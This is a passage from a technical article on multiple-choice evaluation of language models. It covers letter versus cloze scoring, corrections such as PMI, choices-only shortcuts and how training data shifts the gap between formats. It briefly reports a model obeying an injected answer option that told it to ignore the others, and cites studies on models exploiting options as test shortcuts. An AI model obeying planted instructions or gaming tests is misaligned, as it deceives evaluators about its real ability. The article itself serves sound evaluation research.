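Showing the model the options is an easy way to raise the total probability on the listed answers. Wiegreffe and colleagues did this with six models on OpenBookQA, CommonsenseQA and part of MMLU, using up to eight demonstrations. In the letter format, one demonstration brought the total close to 100% for every model. With two demonstrations, competition could have changed the instruction-tuned models' choices on at most 5% of questions.

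Higher probability on the answer options did not always come with higher accuracy. It did for FLAN-T5, an instruction-tuned model from Google, with a perfect rank correlation across settings on all three benchmarks. For OPT 30B, a base model from Meta, the correlation was −0.84 on MMLU and −0.91 on CommonsenseQA. OPT 30B was most accurate when the prompt left out the options, which was also when it gave them the least probability.

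Part of the reason is that listing the options makes a model more likely to use their wording but doesn't by itself indicate which one is right. On MMLU without demonstrations, showing the options without the question raised their combined probability from 0% to 67% on average, but raised accuracy by only about 6 points. Adding the question raised accuracy by about 12 points and the combined probability by about 3.

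Listing the options removes surface form competition, but it also gives the model a new task that base models of OPT's generation often couldn't do, so OPT's result doesn't show that the competition is harmless. Wiegreffe and colleagues advise hiding the options from base models and applying a correction such as PMI, and showing lettered options to instruction-tuned models with no correction. Their advice for base models is out of date. Llama 3 8B, also a base model, scores 21 points higher on OpenBookQA when it sees lettered options than it does with PMI.

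### How much of the gap is normalisation?

On OpenBookQA, switching from no correction to PMI closes nearly half of Llama 3 8B's 40-point format gap. Across Gu and colleagues' 15 models, PMI raises the average cloze score on this benchmark from 33.0% with no correction to 54.1%, and it is the best correction for every model.

The same correction does damage elsewhere. Compared with the per-character score, PMI lowers the 15-model average from 77.6% to 64.1% on PIQA, and from 78.7% to 70.0% on ARC-Easy. For a model whose two formats give similar scores, the choice can even reverse the sign of the format gap. Llama 2 7B scores 54.8% by letter on OpenBookQA and 63.2% on PIQA, which gives these gaps:

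| Correction to the cloze score | Gap on OpenBookQA | Gap on PIQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | +21.0 | −13.5 |
| Per character | +10.2 | −14.3 |
| Per token | +9.8 | −14.5 |
| PMI | −3.0 | +0.3 |

An evaluator who used per-character scores throughout would report a letter score for this model on OpenBookQA and conclude that it had learned the format. With PMI, the evaluator would report a cloze score and might conclude that it had not. OLMES avoids this by fixing the correction for each benchmark, but format gaps reported in different papers may be based on different corrections.

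Better normalisation can't account for the whole gap between letter and cloze scores in strong models. With PMI, the gap on OpenBookQA is 4.6 points for Llama 2 13B, 21.0 for Llama 3 8B and 24.4 for Llama 3 70B. From Llama 2 13B to Llama 3 8B, the letter score rises by 11.8 points while the cloze score falls by 4.6. Either Llama 3 8B knows more science and its cloze score doesn't reflect it, or it is better at using the list of options.

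### Questions that need their options

In the cloze format, an option's score doesn't depend on the other options. This matters most for questions with many right answers. "Which of the following is a physical change?" has thousands, including melting ice, tearing paper and dissolving sugar. The listed answer shares probability with all of them and with its own synonyms. PMI helps because a question about physical changes should make "tearing paper" more likely than usual, even if another answer is more likely still.

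A model doesn't always need to see the options together to compare them. In Borchmann's example about the animal with the greatest mass, it only has to score "horse" above "puppy" and "puppy" above "chicken", and that ranking works for any list.

"None of the above" is harder to handle, because its score would have to be lower than a right answer's and higher than every wrong answer's. But the phrase's probability mostly reflects how often exam writers use it, and nothing in next-token prediction would put it in that range.

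Cloze scoring cannot handle "all of the above" consistently. Take the question "Which of these is a metal?" If the options are iron, copper, zinc and "all of the above", the last must score higher than "iron". If they are iron, wood, glass and "all of the above", "iron" must score higher. Each answer's cloze score is the same in both cases, so a model that gets one right gets the other wrong. Holtzman and colleagues mention such answers as a limit of PMI, and no other correction that scores each answer separately could avoid the problem.

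Models can have trouble with options like "none of the above" even when they see the full list. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) reports that models do worse when that option is the right answer, and that replacing the right answer with some other text doesn't have the same effect.

### Why continuations suit cloze

Few of these difficulties arise when the task is to continue a text. A HellaSwag ending follows directly from the passage and doesn't refer to the other endings. Synonyms still compete, but the model is very unlikely to produce any of the four long endings word for word, so none has the advantage that "puddle" has over "whirlpool bath". In WinoGrande, as in the flipped version of COPA, the scored words are identical for both options, which rules out surface form competition.

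In HellaSwag, people wrote the right endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones. Holtzman and colleagues observe that many wrong endings fit the topic but are strange in themselves. A model that gives ordinary human prose a high probability can therefore reject some of them without using the passage. This is consistent with GPT-3 scoring 43.5% without the passage, and it may explain why PMI, which discounts an ending's own plausibility, does so badly on HellaSwag. The high cloze scores on this benchmark are thus partly a result of how the endings were written.

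### Answering without the question

A model that sees all the options can compare them, and some of this is a legitimate use of knowledge. For example, a model that can recall only that an event took place in the 1780s can still pick the right date if just one of the four options falls in that decade. But a model might also choose an option because it is the only even number, which takes no knowledge of the subject.

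In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) removed the question from multiple-choice prompts to test how well models could answer from the options alone. Each prompt contained four lettered options and the word "Answer:", preceded by 5 to 25 solved examples in the same style. They tested Llama 2 70B, Falcon 40B, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-2 on ARC-Challenge, MMLU and HellaSwag. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model did significantly better than a baseline that always picks the most common answer. Llama 2 scored 58.5% on HellaSwag, 33 points above the baseline.

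They then tested three explanations. The first was that the models had memorised the benchmark. If so, a model should still give the right letter when the options are blank or when all four contain the right answer. With such prompts, the models beat the baseline only once, by a small margin.

The second possibility was that some options look right or wrong on their own. To check this, they left out the question, showed the model one option at a time, and asked whether it was correct. On ARC-Challenge and MMLU, this gave lower scores than showing all four options together, so the models must have used relations between the options. On HellaSwag, Mixtral and Phi-2 scored higher when shown one ending at a time, as one would expect if the machine-written endings can be recognized on their own.

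The third was that a model can infer the missing question. Balepur and colleagues prompted each model to write a question for the four options and then answer it. Accuracy was usually close to that of the options-only prompt, and in 11 of 12 cases it was higher than when the model was given an unrelated question from the same benchmark. They examined 50 ARC items that Llama 2 had answered correctly this way. In 43 of them, one of the options answered the invented question, and in 42% of those 43, the invented question meant the same as the original.

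A model may also know the answers it could have guessed from the options, so an options-only score of 58.5% doesn't mean that 58.5 points of its normal score are undeserved. Suppose any model could get 40% from the options alone, instead of the 25% expected from blind guessing, both on questions it knows and on those it doesn't. A strong model that knows 80% of the answers would then score 88% instead of 85%, and a weak model that knows 20% would score 52% instead of 40%. Guessing from the options adds 3 points to the strong model's score and 12 to the weak model's, which reduces the difference between them from 45 points to 36. In practice the bias towards weak models should be smaller, since Balepur and colleagues found that larger models tend to be better at answering from the options alone.

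Models may also ignore the choices-only shortcut when they can see the question. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, assembled 820 questions from six commonsense datasets to catch models that rely on it. None of the 12 models they tested seemed to do so when given the question. They conclude that models don't rank high on leaderboards just by exploiting the options.

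### Which choices does the question decide?

Cho, So and Lee (2025), in *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, compare how much the options influence decisions in each format. They take the two highest-scoring options for each question and measure the first one's lead over the second. Then they delete the question and measure the lead again. If more than half of the original lead remains, they count the decision as driven by the options. By this measure, the options drive about 50% to 60% of decisions in the cloze format, and about 20% to 40% in the letter and hybrid formats.

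Hiding the options seems to make them more influential because the two percentages measure different faults. In a cloze run, the part of the score that remains without the question comes mainly from how probable the phrase usually is, as in the puddle example. In a letter run, that part includes clues from the list and any preference for a particular letter.

Cho and colleagues show how serious the cloze fault can be by replacing one wrong option with "Hello, everyone." Without a length correction, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct chose the greeting on 93% of HellaSwag questions, and its accuracy fell by 54 points. With the per-token correction, it still chose a longer greeting on 41% of ARC-Challenge questions. In the letter format, when one MMLU option told the model to ignore the others and claimed a certain letter was best, the model chose that letter 27% of the time.

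Their remedy is a score called NPSQ (normalised probability shift by the question). In the cloze format it amounts to PMI divided by how improbable the answer was to begin with:

NPSQ = [ln P(answer|question) − ln P(answer)] / [−ln P(answer)]

With this score, fewer than 0.2% of choices went to either greeting. The score raised accuracy in the cloze format and slightly lowered it in the other two. The main comparison is with uncorrected and per-token scores, so it doesn't show whether NPSQ improves on ordinary PMI.

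Their breakdown of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's uncorrected MMLU results bears on the format gap itself. The figures are percentages of all questions.

| Decision | Cloze | Letter |
|---|---|---|
| Driven by the question, right | 28.2 | 53.8 |
| Driven by the question, wrong | 19.8 | 22.6 |
| Driven by the options, right | 16.4 | 14.1 |
| Driven by the options, wrong | 35.6 | 9.6 |

The letter score is 67.8% and the cloze score is 44.6%, a gap of about 23 points. Right answers driven by the question account for the whole gap. The letter format has 25.6 points more of these, and 2.3 points fewer right answers driven by the options. So its lead here doesn't seem to come from clues that work without the question. The lead could still come from elimination, because when a model uses the question to rule out three options, its answer counts as driven by the question, even if it could never have produced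 the fourth option unaided.

### Is the higher letter score the truer one?

The case for the letter score is strongest against an uncorrected cloze score, which can be lower just because some phrases are more common than others. It is also strong for questions that make little sense without their options. But the letter score could overstate how well a model would answer someone who has no list of options to give it. In Ai2's tests with Jeopardy questions, for instance, models did much better when they picked a letter than when they wrote the answer. The best-of-formats rule can't correct for this, because it keeps the letter score whenever the list helps a model more than the format's other difficulties hurt it.

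Cloze scoring also gives the model some help, because the evaluator compares only four candidates. The model never has to produce the right answer itself, and a random guess is still correct 25% of the time. Evaluators can remove this help completely only by having the model write its answer without seeing the options. *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?* (2024) found a low correlation between models' multiple-choice answers and their long written answers to the same questions.

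Newer models may gain more from the list than older ones. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* compares 27 models on 15 benchmarks, with the options either visible before the model starts to reason or absent. Models built for reasoning were especially good at using the options. Balepur (2026) is less worried in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*. Reasoning improved accuracy in about half of the cases when models saw only the options, and the written reasoning showed them using respectable strategies such as inferring the missing question. Inferring a question takes knowledge, so it isn't cheating in the way that spotting the only even number is, but it doesn't help a person who asks an open question.

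For a long time, the practical objection to written answers was that they were hard to grade. Chandak and colleagues (2025) propose answer matching. The evaluator selects benchmark questions that have only one right answer even without the options, lets the model reply freely, and asks a second language model whether the reply means the same as the answer in the key. The second model needs only the ability to recognise a paraphrase, not knowledge of the subject. Chandak and colleagues also trained classifiers on the options alone and found significant shortcuts even on MMLU, whose questions people wrote for real exams. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, note that answer matching sometimes agrees better with human judgement than multiple choice does, but that grading models can be biased and inconsistent.

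Liu and colleagues took questions from six benchmarks, including MMLU, and kept those that at least three of four language models judged answerable without options. They rewrote each of the 11,842 remaining questions as multiple-choice, true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions. Models that solved a question in one form often failed it in another. GLM4-9B, an open model, solved only 12% of the questions in all four forms. That figure partly reflects how hard the questions are, but questions that obviously need their options can't explain the inconsistency between forms, because the screening had removed most of them.

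A panel of three language models graded the written answers. On a sample of 200 responses, its grades agreed with the human majority 95.3% of the time. That is good enough to detect a 20-point gap between picking and writing an answer, but the errors could matter when two models are only a few points apart. Answer matching also can't measure how much seeing the options helps on questions such as "Which of the following is a physical change?", because the evaluator has to drop or rewrite these questions first.

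## How training on question formats changes the gap

A model's format gap depends on its training data. Developers can change the gap a lot without meaning to, and it also changes during a single training run.

### When the letter score starts to rise

Gu and colleagues tested checkpoints of OLMo-7B-0424 in both formats on MMLU's validation questions. For roughly the first 400 billion of about 2.05 trillion training tokens, the letter score stayed at chance while the cloze score was already informative. The letter score then climbed past the cloze score, which levelled off. Under the best-of-formats rule, the reported score would climb faster once the letter score passed the cloze score, even if the model were still learning facts at the same rate.

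Smaller models can take longer to learn the letter format. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) ran a competition at NeurIPS 2025 to find better tests for early training. TII's *NeurIPS 2025 E2LMC* (2026) tracks models of 0.5, 1 and 3 billion parameters over their first 200 billion training tokens. Their letter scores on MMLU stayed around 25%, and larger models didn't reliably beat smaller ones. With the cloze format and no length correction, scores rose with training and separated the model sizes.

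Twelve of the 128 registered teams made at least one valid submission. TII gave half the weight to how smoothly scores rose during training. Another 40% depended on how far a model trained on scientific text outscored one trained on web text, and the last 10% on whether early results predicted the later ranking of two model designs.

Two of the three winning teams kept MMLU in the cloze format but replaced accuracy with a measure of confidence:

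- Morai: ln P(right answer) − average of ln P(wrong answer) over the wrong options
- Noor: ln P(right answer) − ln P(most probable wrong answer)

Noor's measure is positive exactly when the model would get the question right by uncorrected cloze, but it can improve while the answer is still wrong. Both teams dropped questions on which the models weren't improving. Morai kept the half of MMLU on which the right answer's probability had risen most, which lifted its competition score from 0.72 to 0.80. Selecting questions this way makes a rising curve partly predetermined, although TII withheld some checkpoints to limit overfitting. The third team, Shaikespear, scored only the right answer's log-probability on MMLU-Pro and did worse than with plain accuracy (0.63 against 0.75).

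### A 24-point improvement on MMLU

Ai2 first released OLMo-7B-0424 under the name OLMo 1.7-7B. The announcement, Ai2's *OLMo 1.7–7B* (2024), had "A 24 point improvement on MMLU" in its title. Gu and colleagues tested the model and its predecessor, OLMo-7B, in both formats:

| MMLU | Letter | Cloze | Format gap | Reported under OLMES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 28.3 | 40.5 | −12.2 | 40.5 (cloze) |
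| OLMo-7B-0424 | 54.4 | 42.4 | +12.0 | 54.4 (letter) |
| Change | +26.1 | +1.9 | +24.2 | +13.9 |

The new model gained 26.1 points in the letter format, 1.9 in the cloze format and 13.9 under the best-of-formats rule. The 13.9 is the cloze gain of 1.9 plus the new model's 12.0-point gap between formats, so most of the improvement under that rule comes from the switch from cloze to letters.

Both models behind Ai2's 24-point gain answered by letter. Ai2's *Model Card for OLMo 1.7-7B-hf* labels the row "MMLU (5 shot MC)" and gives 28.3 for the old model and 52.0 for the new one. But the old model was close to chance, so the gain compares a model that could hardly use the format with one that could. The announcement also placed the new model above Llama 2 7B. Gu and colleagues measured the same order by letter, 54.4% to 46.2%, but by cloze Llama 2 7B leads, 44.4% to 42.4%.

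Across the model card's ten benchmarks other than MMLU and GSM8K, the average gain is only half a point. Scores on OpenBookQA, HellaSwag and PIQA each fell by less than a point, and ARC-Challenge fell from 48.5 to 42.5. The card doesn't give a format for these rows, but its ARC-Challenge scores for Llama 2 7B, Falcon-7B and MPT-7B match those Gu and colleagues identify as cloze scores from the original OLMo paper. The score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 8.5 to 29.0, so the new model had improved at more than choosing answer letters.

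Under OLMES, the pattern on MMLU recurs on several other benchmarks:

| Change from OLMo-7B to OLMo-7B-0424 | Letter | Cloze | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | +39.7 | +4.8 | +20.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | +65.0 | −0.4 | +15.0 |
| OpenBookQA | +41.6 | +4.0 | +12.8 |
| Social IQA | +41.0 | −1.6 | +19.6 |
| HellaSwag | +25.0 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Average of all ten benchmarks | +32.3 | +2.7 | +10.2 |

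HellaSwag is an exception in the last column because both models score higher on it with the cloze format, so the reported score does not reflect the large gain with the letter format.

### What Ai2 changed

The new model had the same number of layers as the old one and trained on slightly fewer tokens (2.05 trillion against 2.5 trillion), so longer training can't explain the change. Ai2 filtered the web text more strictly, removed more duplicates, doubled the model's context length, and added a second training stage with better data. It also added new data sources, including Flan.

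Flan is a likely reason for the jump in letter scores. In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) describe more than 1,800 language tasks that Google researchers had rewritten as instructions with answers, some with demonstrations in the prompt. They kept MMLU out of the collection to use it as a test.

In one experiment, they fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on Flan with and without the training prompts that contain demonstrations. Leaving those prompts out lowered its MMLU score from 52.4 to 38.7 when the test prompt had demonstrations, but only from 50.3 to 47.3 when it had none. Both tests covered the same subject matter, so the larger loss must come mostly from a lack of practice with prompts that contain demonstrations.

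Ai2's *Dolma* (2023), which documents the data, reports that Flan contributed 16.5 billion tokens to the new mixture, or just under 1%. If Ai2 mixed it in evenly, the model had seen roughly 4 billion Flan tokens when its letter score began to rise. The second stage used all the Flan data in only 50 billion tokens, so Flan could have made up a third of that stage. But Ai2 says this stage added 2 to 3 points. If that holds for MMLU, most of the letter gain came earlier, when Flan was a small part of the data.

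None of this shows that Flan was the cause. Code could also be the cause, since further training on code was associated with much better letter scores in Codex. But that seems less likely here, because code already made up about 13% of an earlier version of Dolma, compared with 15% of the new one. Settling the question would require training the same model on the new mixture without Flan.

### Does a flat cloze score mean no new knowledge?

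The 1.9-point cloze gain is probably not noise, as it is about three standard errors on MMLU's 14,042 questions. But it could understate how much the model's knowledge grew, so the rest of the gain may not all come from practice at multiple choice.

Cloze scores on MMLU also rise slowly between models that differ a lot. From Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 13B, the cloze score rises by 3.2 points and the letter score by 9.6. From Llama 3 8B to Llama 3 70B, the rises are 9.6 and 13.2. In models that can already answer by letter, a cloze point therefore corresponds to about 1.4 to 3 letter points. At those rates, the cloze gain of 1.9 points would correspond to a letter gain of about 3 to 6. This estimate is rough, because some of the Llama models' letter gains may also come from practice with the format. Still, it suggests that the new model learned more than its cloze gain suggests, but much less than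 a gain of 26 points would. The 13.9 points under the best-of-formats rule also look too high.

A model can also learn to use a fact in one format before it can use it in another. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) follows individual facts through a model's training and tests each one in six ways. The model became competent at completing a sentence and filling in a blank after 70,000 training steps, at open questions after 85,000 and at multiple choice after 99,000. It could not judge whether a statement was true until much later, in a final stage of training on long texts.

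The same study checked whether a fact the model could already retrieve in one task also became retrievable in a second task by the expected time. This happened in 72.3% of cases when the second task was multiple choice, but in only 31.9% when it was sentence completion. A developer who tested only sentence completion would have missed many facts the model could retrieve in other ways. However, sentence completion in this study appears to require producing the answer, which is harder than ranking four given answers as in the cloze format. Some of the multiple-choice successes may also be lucky guesses. The figures therefore show that a model can retrieve a fact in one format but not in another, but not how often this happened in OLMo's cloze scores.

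### A small model that beats a large one

CommonsenseQA gives the oddest result in Gu and colleagues' tables:

| CommonsenseQA | Letter | Cloze |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B-0424 | 85.8 | 70.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 83.2 | 75.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 73.9 | 69.9 |

OLMo-7B-0424 beats a model with ten times as many parameters by 2.6 points in the letter format, though a lead that small on 1,221 questions could be due to chance, and it trails by 5.4 points in the cloze format. On other benchmarks, the larger model is far ahead in the letter format, leading by 26.8 points on ARC-Challenge, 25.4 on MMLU and 24.8 on OpenBookQA. Social IQA is the only other benchmark where OLMo comes within three points of it in that format.

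General skill at answering by letter can't explain this pattern, because it should help on all these benchmarks. A more specific explanation is that the training data contained questions from CommonsenseQA's training set. These wouldn't reveal the test answers, but they would teach the model what the benchmark's questions are like and which kinds of answers their writers preferred.

The evidence for this is suggestive but indirect. Longpre and colleagues confirm that ARC and BoolQ are in the Flan collection. They also evaluate on CommonsenseQA, which they list with step-by-step reasoning tasks rather than with the benchmarks they held out of training. Ai2 sampled from the collection to balance its parts, and the documentation doesn't list which question sets remained. Having ARC in the collection doesn't seem to have given OLMo an unusual ARC score, since its 66.9% by letter is about the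 same as Llama 2 13B's. Dolma is public, so anyone could check whether it contains CommonsenseQA questions.

The new training also changed the cloze scores on this benchmark, but the prescribed correction, PMI, hides this. With PMI, OLMo's score fell by 0.4 points from the old model to the new one. With no correction it rose by 2.6 points, but it fell by 6.5 when normalized per character and by 8.9 when normalized per token. The cloze score is therefore not a fixed baseline when a model is trained on question formats.

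### Giving every model the same practice

If some models have had more practice than others, an evaluator can try to give them all the same amount before the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) use this idea to compare older and newer models in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They define "training on the test task" as using knowledge of the evaluation tasks when training a model. They don't consider this cheating, as training on the test questions would be, but they argue that it distorts comparisons.

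Their adjustment has three steps:

1. Choose training data relevant to the benchmark's task.
2. Fine-tune every model on that same data.
3. Test the fine-tuned models and compare their scores.

A model already trained heavily on the question format should gain little in the second step, while a model with no such training should catch up.

On MMLU, newer models at first seemed to get more accuracy from the same amount of computation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that, after the adjustment, old and new models followed the same relationship between computation and accuracy. Among the models studied, the newer ones' apparent advantage on MMLU therefore came largely from better preparation for the task.

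The adjustment also affects the evidence for emergent abilities, which seem to be absent in small models and then appear suddenly in larger ones. A standard example is MMLU accuracy by letter, which stays near 25% over a wide range of model sizes and then rises sharply. When every model received the same task training, the rise began at a much smaller size. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that emergence largely disappears after the adjustment, including in cases that the choice of metric couldn't explain. (Another common explanation for emergence is that all-or-nothing metrics hide gradual progress.) The OLMo curve has a similar shape within one training run, and its early cloze scores show that the model was learning before its letter score rose.

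Researchers could apply the method to the two OLMo models by giving both the same multiple-choice training and then testing them by letter. If the 26-point difference shrank to a few points, lack of practice with the format would be the main explanation. If most of it remained, the new model would probably know more, although it could also be better at learning from fine-tuning. Bunn and colleagues apply the same reasoning when they teach checkpoints the format before testing them.

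### Do benchmarks then agree?

Benchmarks often rank the same models differently. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, asked how much of this disagreement comes from unequal preparation. For each of 24 benchmarks, they fine-tuned 61 models on the training set and then evaluated them on the test set.

Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 when agreement is no better than chance. The average over pairs of benchmarks was 0.52 without the extra training and 0.76 with it. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks on average put about 24% of model pairs in opposite orders before the training and about 12% after it.

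Within a single model family, agreement became nearly perfect. The table of scores also became "essentially rank one", meaning that each score is roughly one number for the model multiplied by one number for the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues recommend the procedure as a default part of benchmarking.

Rankings can agree more closely without becoming more accurate. If one model is better at commonsense questions because its developers chose its data well, fine-tuning every model on such questions could erase that advantage. The rankings would then agree more closely because a real difference had disappeared. The procedure measures what a model can do after fine-tuning, and Zhang and colleagues accept that direct tests are still useful for judging a model as it is. The procedure also requires access to the model's weights and a suitable training set, and it doesn't compare letter with cloze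 scores.

A follow-up, *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), removes the need for a training set by adapting each model at test time with reinforcement learning. Model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, two sets of maths problems, became much more alike, as they do after ordinary fine-tuning. This makes it less likely that fine-tuning brings rankings together only by teaching every model the same facts. Adapting a model at test time could overfit it to the test questions, so the researchers also checked the method on held-out test sets.

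### Training on several formats at once

Developers could also train a model so that its answers depend less on the format. Liu and colleagues tried this by fine-tuning models on the questions they had rewritten in four forms. Each form had three wordings, and a question counted as solved in that form if the model got at least two of them right. No question appeared in both the training and test sets, even in a different form.

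They compared five conditions for GLM4-9B. The percentages show the share of test questions that the model solved.

| Fine-tuning | Multiple choice | True or false | Fill in the blank | Open | At least one form | All four forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 62.6 | 24.8 | 26.6 | 76.7 | 12.1 |
| Multiple choice only | 53.2 | 63.5 | 22.6 | 26.6 | 81.6 | 12.1 |
| 30% of questions in four forms, chosen at random | 51.6 | 73.9 | 28.0 | 30.7 | 90.4 | 17.0 |
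| 30% in four forms, chosen for inconsistency | 51.1 | 73.9 | 28.4 | 30.7 | 90.2 | 17.8 |
| All questions in four forms | 52.7 | 77.5 | 32.5 | 34.2 | 92.2 | 19.6 |

The conditions in the three middle rows used equal amounts of training data, and the one in the last row used about twice as much. In the two 30% conditions, the remaining questions appeared only as multiple choice. To select inconsistent questions, Liu and colleagues picked those on which the untrained model's accuracy varied most between forms.

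The second row shows, under controlled conditions, what may have happened to OLMo. Training on multiple choice alone raised the multiple-choice score by 5.5 points and left the open-question score unchanged, so the gap grew from 21.1 to 26.6 points. Training on all four forms raised both scores and narrowed the gap to 18.4 points. The scores come from written replies, so they don't directly measure the difference between letter and cloze scoring, but they show that the choice of training questions can widen or narrow a gap between formats.

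Liu and colleagues measure robustness as the share of questions solved in all four forms among those solved in at least one. Multiple-choice training lowered robustness slightly, from 15.8% to 14.8%, because the model solved more questions in at least one form while the number solved in all four stayed the same. The drop therefore doesn't mean the model became less consistent on questions it could already answer. Guessing also inflates the number solved in at least one form, since a model that guessed independently on three true-or-false wordings would "solve" half of the questions.

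The results were similar for Llama 3.1 8B. Full training doubled the share of questions solved in all four forms from 6.7% to 13.4%, while multiple-choice training barely changed it (6.8%). For this model, choosing inconsistent questions had no clear advantage over choosing at random. Using a larger model helped more than training. GLM4-32B solved 26.0% of questions in all four forms without fine-tuning, compared with 19.6% for the trained 9B model, and training raised the larger model's share to 31.1%.

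All of these models still fail most questions in at least one form, though faulty rewrites may account for some of the failures. People who checked a sample judged that about 8% of the rewrites did not preserve the intended answer and about 9% were not self-contained.

The gains were also much smaller on questions from outside the six training benchmarks. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, full training raised GLM4-9B's accuracy on open questions by only 1.2 points, from 23.4% to 24.6%, compared with 7.6 points on Liu and colleagues' test set. Multiple-choice training gave the best multiple-choice score on BIG-Bench Hard (56.0%) but the worst open score (22.3%). The larger gains on the original test set may therefore reflect training on questions from the same benchmarks as much as a general ability to handle different formats.

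## Predicting the better format from the question

Training changes a model's format gap, but the gap also varies by benchmark, and the same model can have a large positive gap on one and a large negative gap on another. Lee and colleagues tried to explain this variation, which the best-of-formats rule only records. They argue that the better format depends on the task, follows much the same pattern in every model, and can differ between questions in the same benchmark. They then trained a program to choose a format for each question based on its text.

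### Do all models prefer the same format?

They tested 22 models with 0.6 to 24 billion parameters: ten Qwen3 models from Alibaba, six Llama models from Meta and six models from Mistral. Half were base models and the other half were their instruction-tuned versions. The table shows average scores without demonstrations, with every cloze score normalised by number of tokens. The last column gives the average gap with one demonstration, calculated from the scores in the paper's appendix.

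| Benchmark | Letter | Cloze | Format gap | Gap with one demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8 | 41.5 | +36.3 | +31.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 69.4 | 39.7 | +29.7 | +9.9 |
| OpenBookQA | 73.5 | 43.9 | +29.6 | +31.8 |
| ARC-Easy | 89.1 | 62.6 | +26.5 | +16.1 |
| MMLU | 63.6 | 40.1 | +23.5 | +20.8 |
| WinoGrande | 58.1 | 65.6 | −7.5 | −4.9 |
| PIQA | 60.3 | 78.0 | −17.8 | −1.0 |
| HellaSwag | 34.4 | 70.8 | −36.4 | −8.6 |

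Models score higher on average with letters on the five benchmarks made of questions, and with cloze on the three that Lee and colleagues class as continuations. A statistical test on each benchmark rejects an average gap of zero (p < 0.001). The test doesn't show that every model scores higher with the same format, because the average can differ from zero even if some models have the opposite gap.

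The gap depends on the benchmark. Without demonstrations, all 22 models have a larger gap on ARC-Challenge than on HellaSwag. Whether the gap is positive or negative also depends on the model. Mistral Small 24B Instruct does better by letter on all eight benchmarks, even without demonstrations. On HellaSwag it scores 86.3% by letter and 80.7% by cloze, while its base model scores 25.2% and 81.0%. Both models got the same benchmark and prompt, so the difference must come from the later training.

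With five demonstrations, Llama 3.2 1B scores higher with the cloze format on all eight benchmarks, while Qwen3-14B scores higher with the letter format on all eight.

Gu and colleagues found similar disagreement with five demonstrations and different prompts. On HellaSwag, Qwen2-7B and Gemma 2 9B did better by letter, while Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B did better by cloze. All four models are roughly the same size. Gu and colleagues suggested that letters might eventually overtake cloze on HellaSwag and WinoGrande as models improved.

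### What one demonstration changes

The HellaSwag average of 34.4% by letter combines very different results. Fifteen of the 22 models score below 31%, close to the chance level of 25%, while Mistral Small 24B Instruct scores 86.3%. A single solved example in the prompt transforms some of the low scores and leaves others almost unchanged:

| HellaSwag | Letter, no demonstration | Letter, one demonstration | Cloze, one demonstration |
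|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 29.2 | 84.5 | 76.4 |
| Mistral Small 24B Base | 25.2 | 74.6 | 81.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 25.3 | 38.3 | 78.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.1 | 25.5 | 62.4 |

With one demonstration, Qwen3-8B-Base gains 55 points and overtakes its cloze score. One demonstration can't have taught it how stories continue, so it must already have been able to judge the endings in a list. It could also already match options to letters, because it scores 92.5% on ARC-Challenge when answering by letter without demonstrations.

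The prompt may explain the failure. Lee and colleagues' HellaSwag prompt has "Context:", then the unfinished passage, the lettered endings and the word "Completion:". It doesn't include an instruction to choose one of the endings or to answer with a letter. A base model might reasonably predict that the text of an ending comes next. The small probabilities it gives to the four letters may then not reflect which ending fits best. A demonstration shows that a letter should follow "Completion:". The OLMES prompt for HellaSwag also includes the instruction "Choose the best continuation:".

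PIQA and HellaSwag prompts both use the labels "Context:" and "Completion:", whereas prompts for the question benchmarks use "Question:" and "Answer:". The apparent advantage of cloze on continuation tasks could therefore come partly from this difference in wording. A simple test would be to run HellaSwag with the "Question:" and "Answer:" labels, still without demonstrations.

With one demonstration, seven of the 22 models score higher when answering by letter on HellaSwag, and 11 do on PIQA. The seven are Mistral Small 24B Instruct and all six Qwen3 models with at least four billion parameters. For these seven, the negative gap on HellaSwag isn't a fixed feature of the task.

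Smaller or older models may still do poorly when answering by letter, even after seeing demonstrations. Mistral 7B reaches only 43.4% with ten demonstrations, and Llama 3.2 1B stays at chance. Lee and colleagues are right that demonstrations often fail to close the gap between formats.

Demonstrations help in the cloze format too. On CommonsenseQA, Qwen3-8B-Base scores 31.1% by cloze without a demonstration and 70.8% with one, which cuts its format gap from 54.8 points to 13.9. Without demonstrations, the cloze prompt is just the question, so little in it indicates that a short answer should follow. Several of the gaps in the first table therefore partly measure how well a model predicts the kind of answer the evaluator expects.

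### Labels based on the form of the question

If the task determines the better format, a reader might be able to tell from a question which format suits it. Lee and colleagues tested this by writing grammar-based rules. The rules assigned the cloze label only if one of the options could fit into the question's text to make a coherent statement, as in "We see a bottle of face wash. We", where each option finishes the sentence. They assigned the letter label to questions that required comparing the options, such as "Which item is used for protection from chemical splashing?"

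They labelled 200 training questions from each benchmark in this way and used the labels to train DeBERTaV3, a Microsoft language model small enough to classify questions with little compute. This selector assigned a format to each test question, and the language model being evaluated answered in that format.

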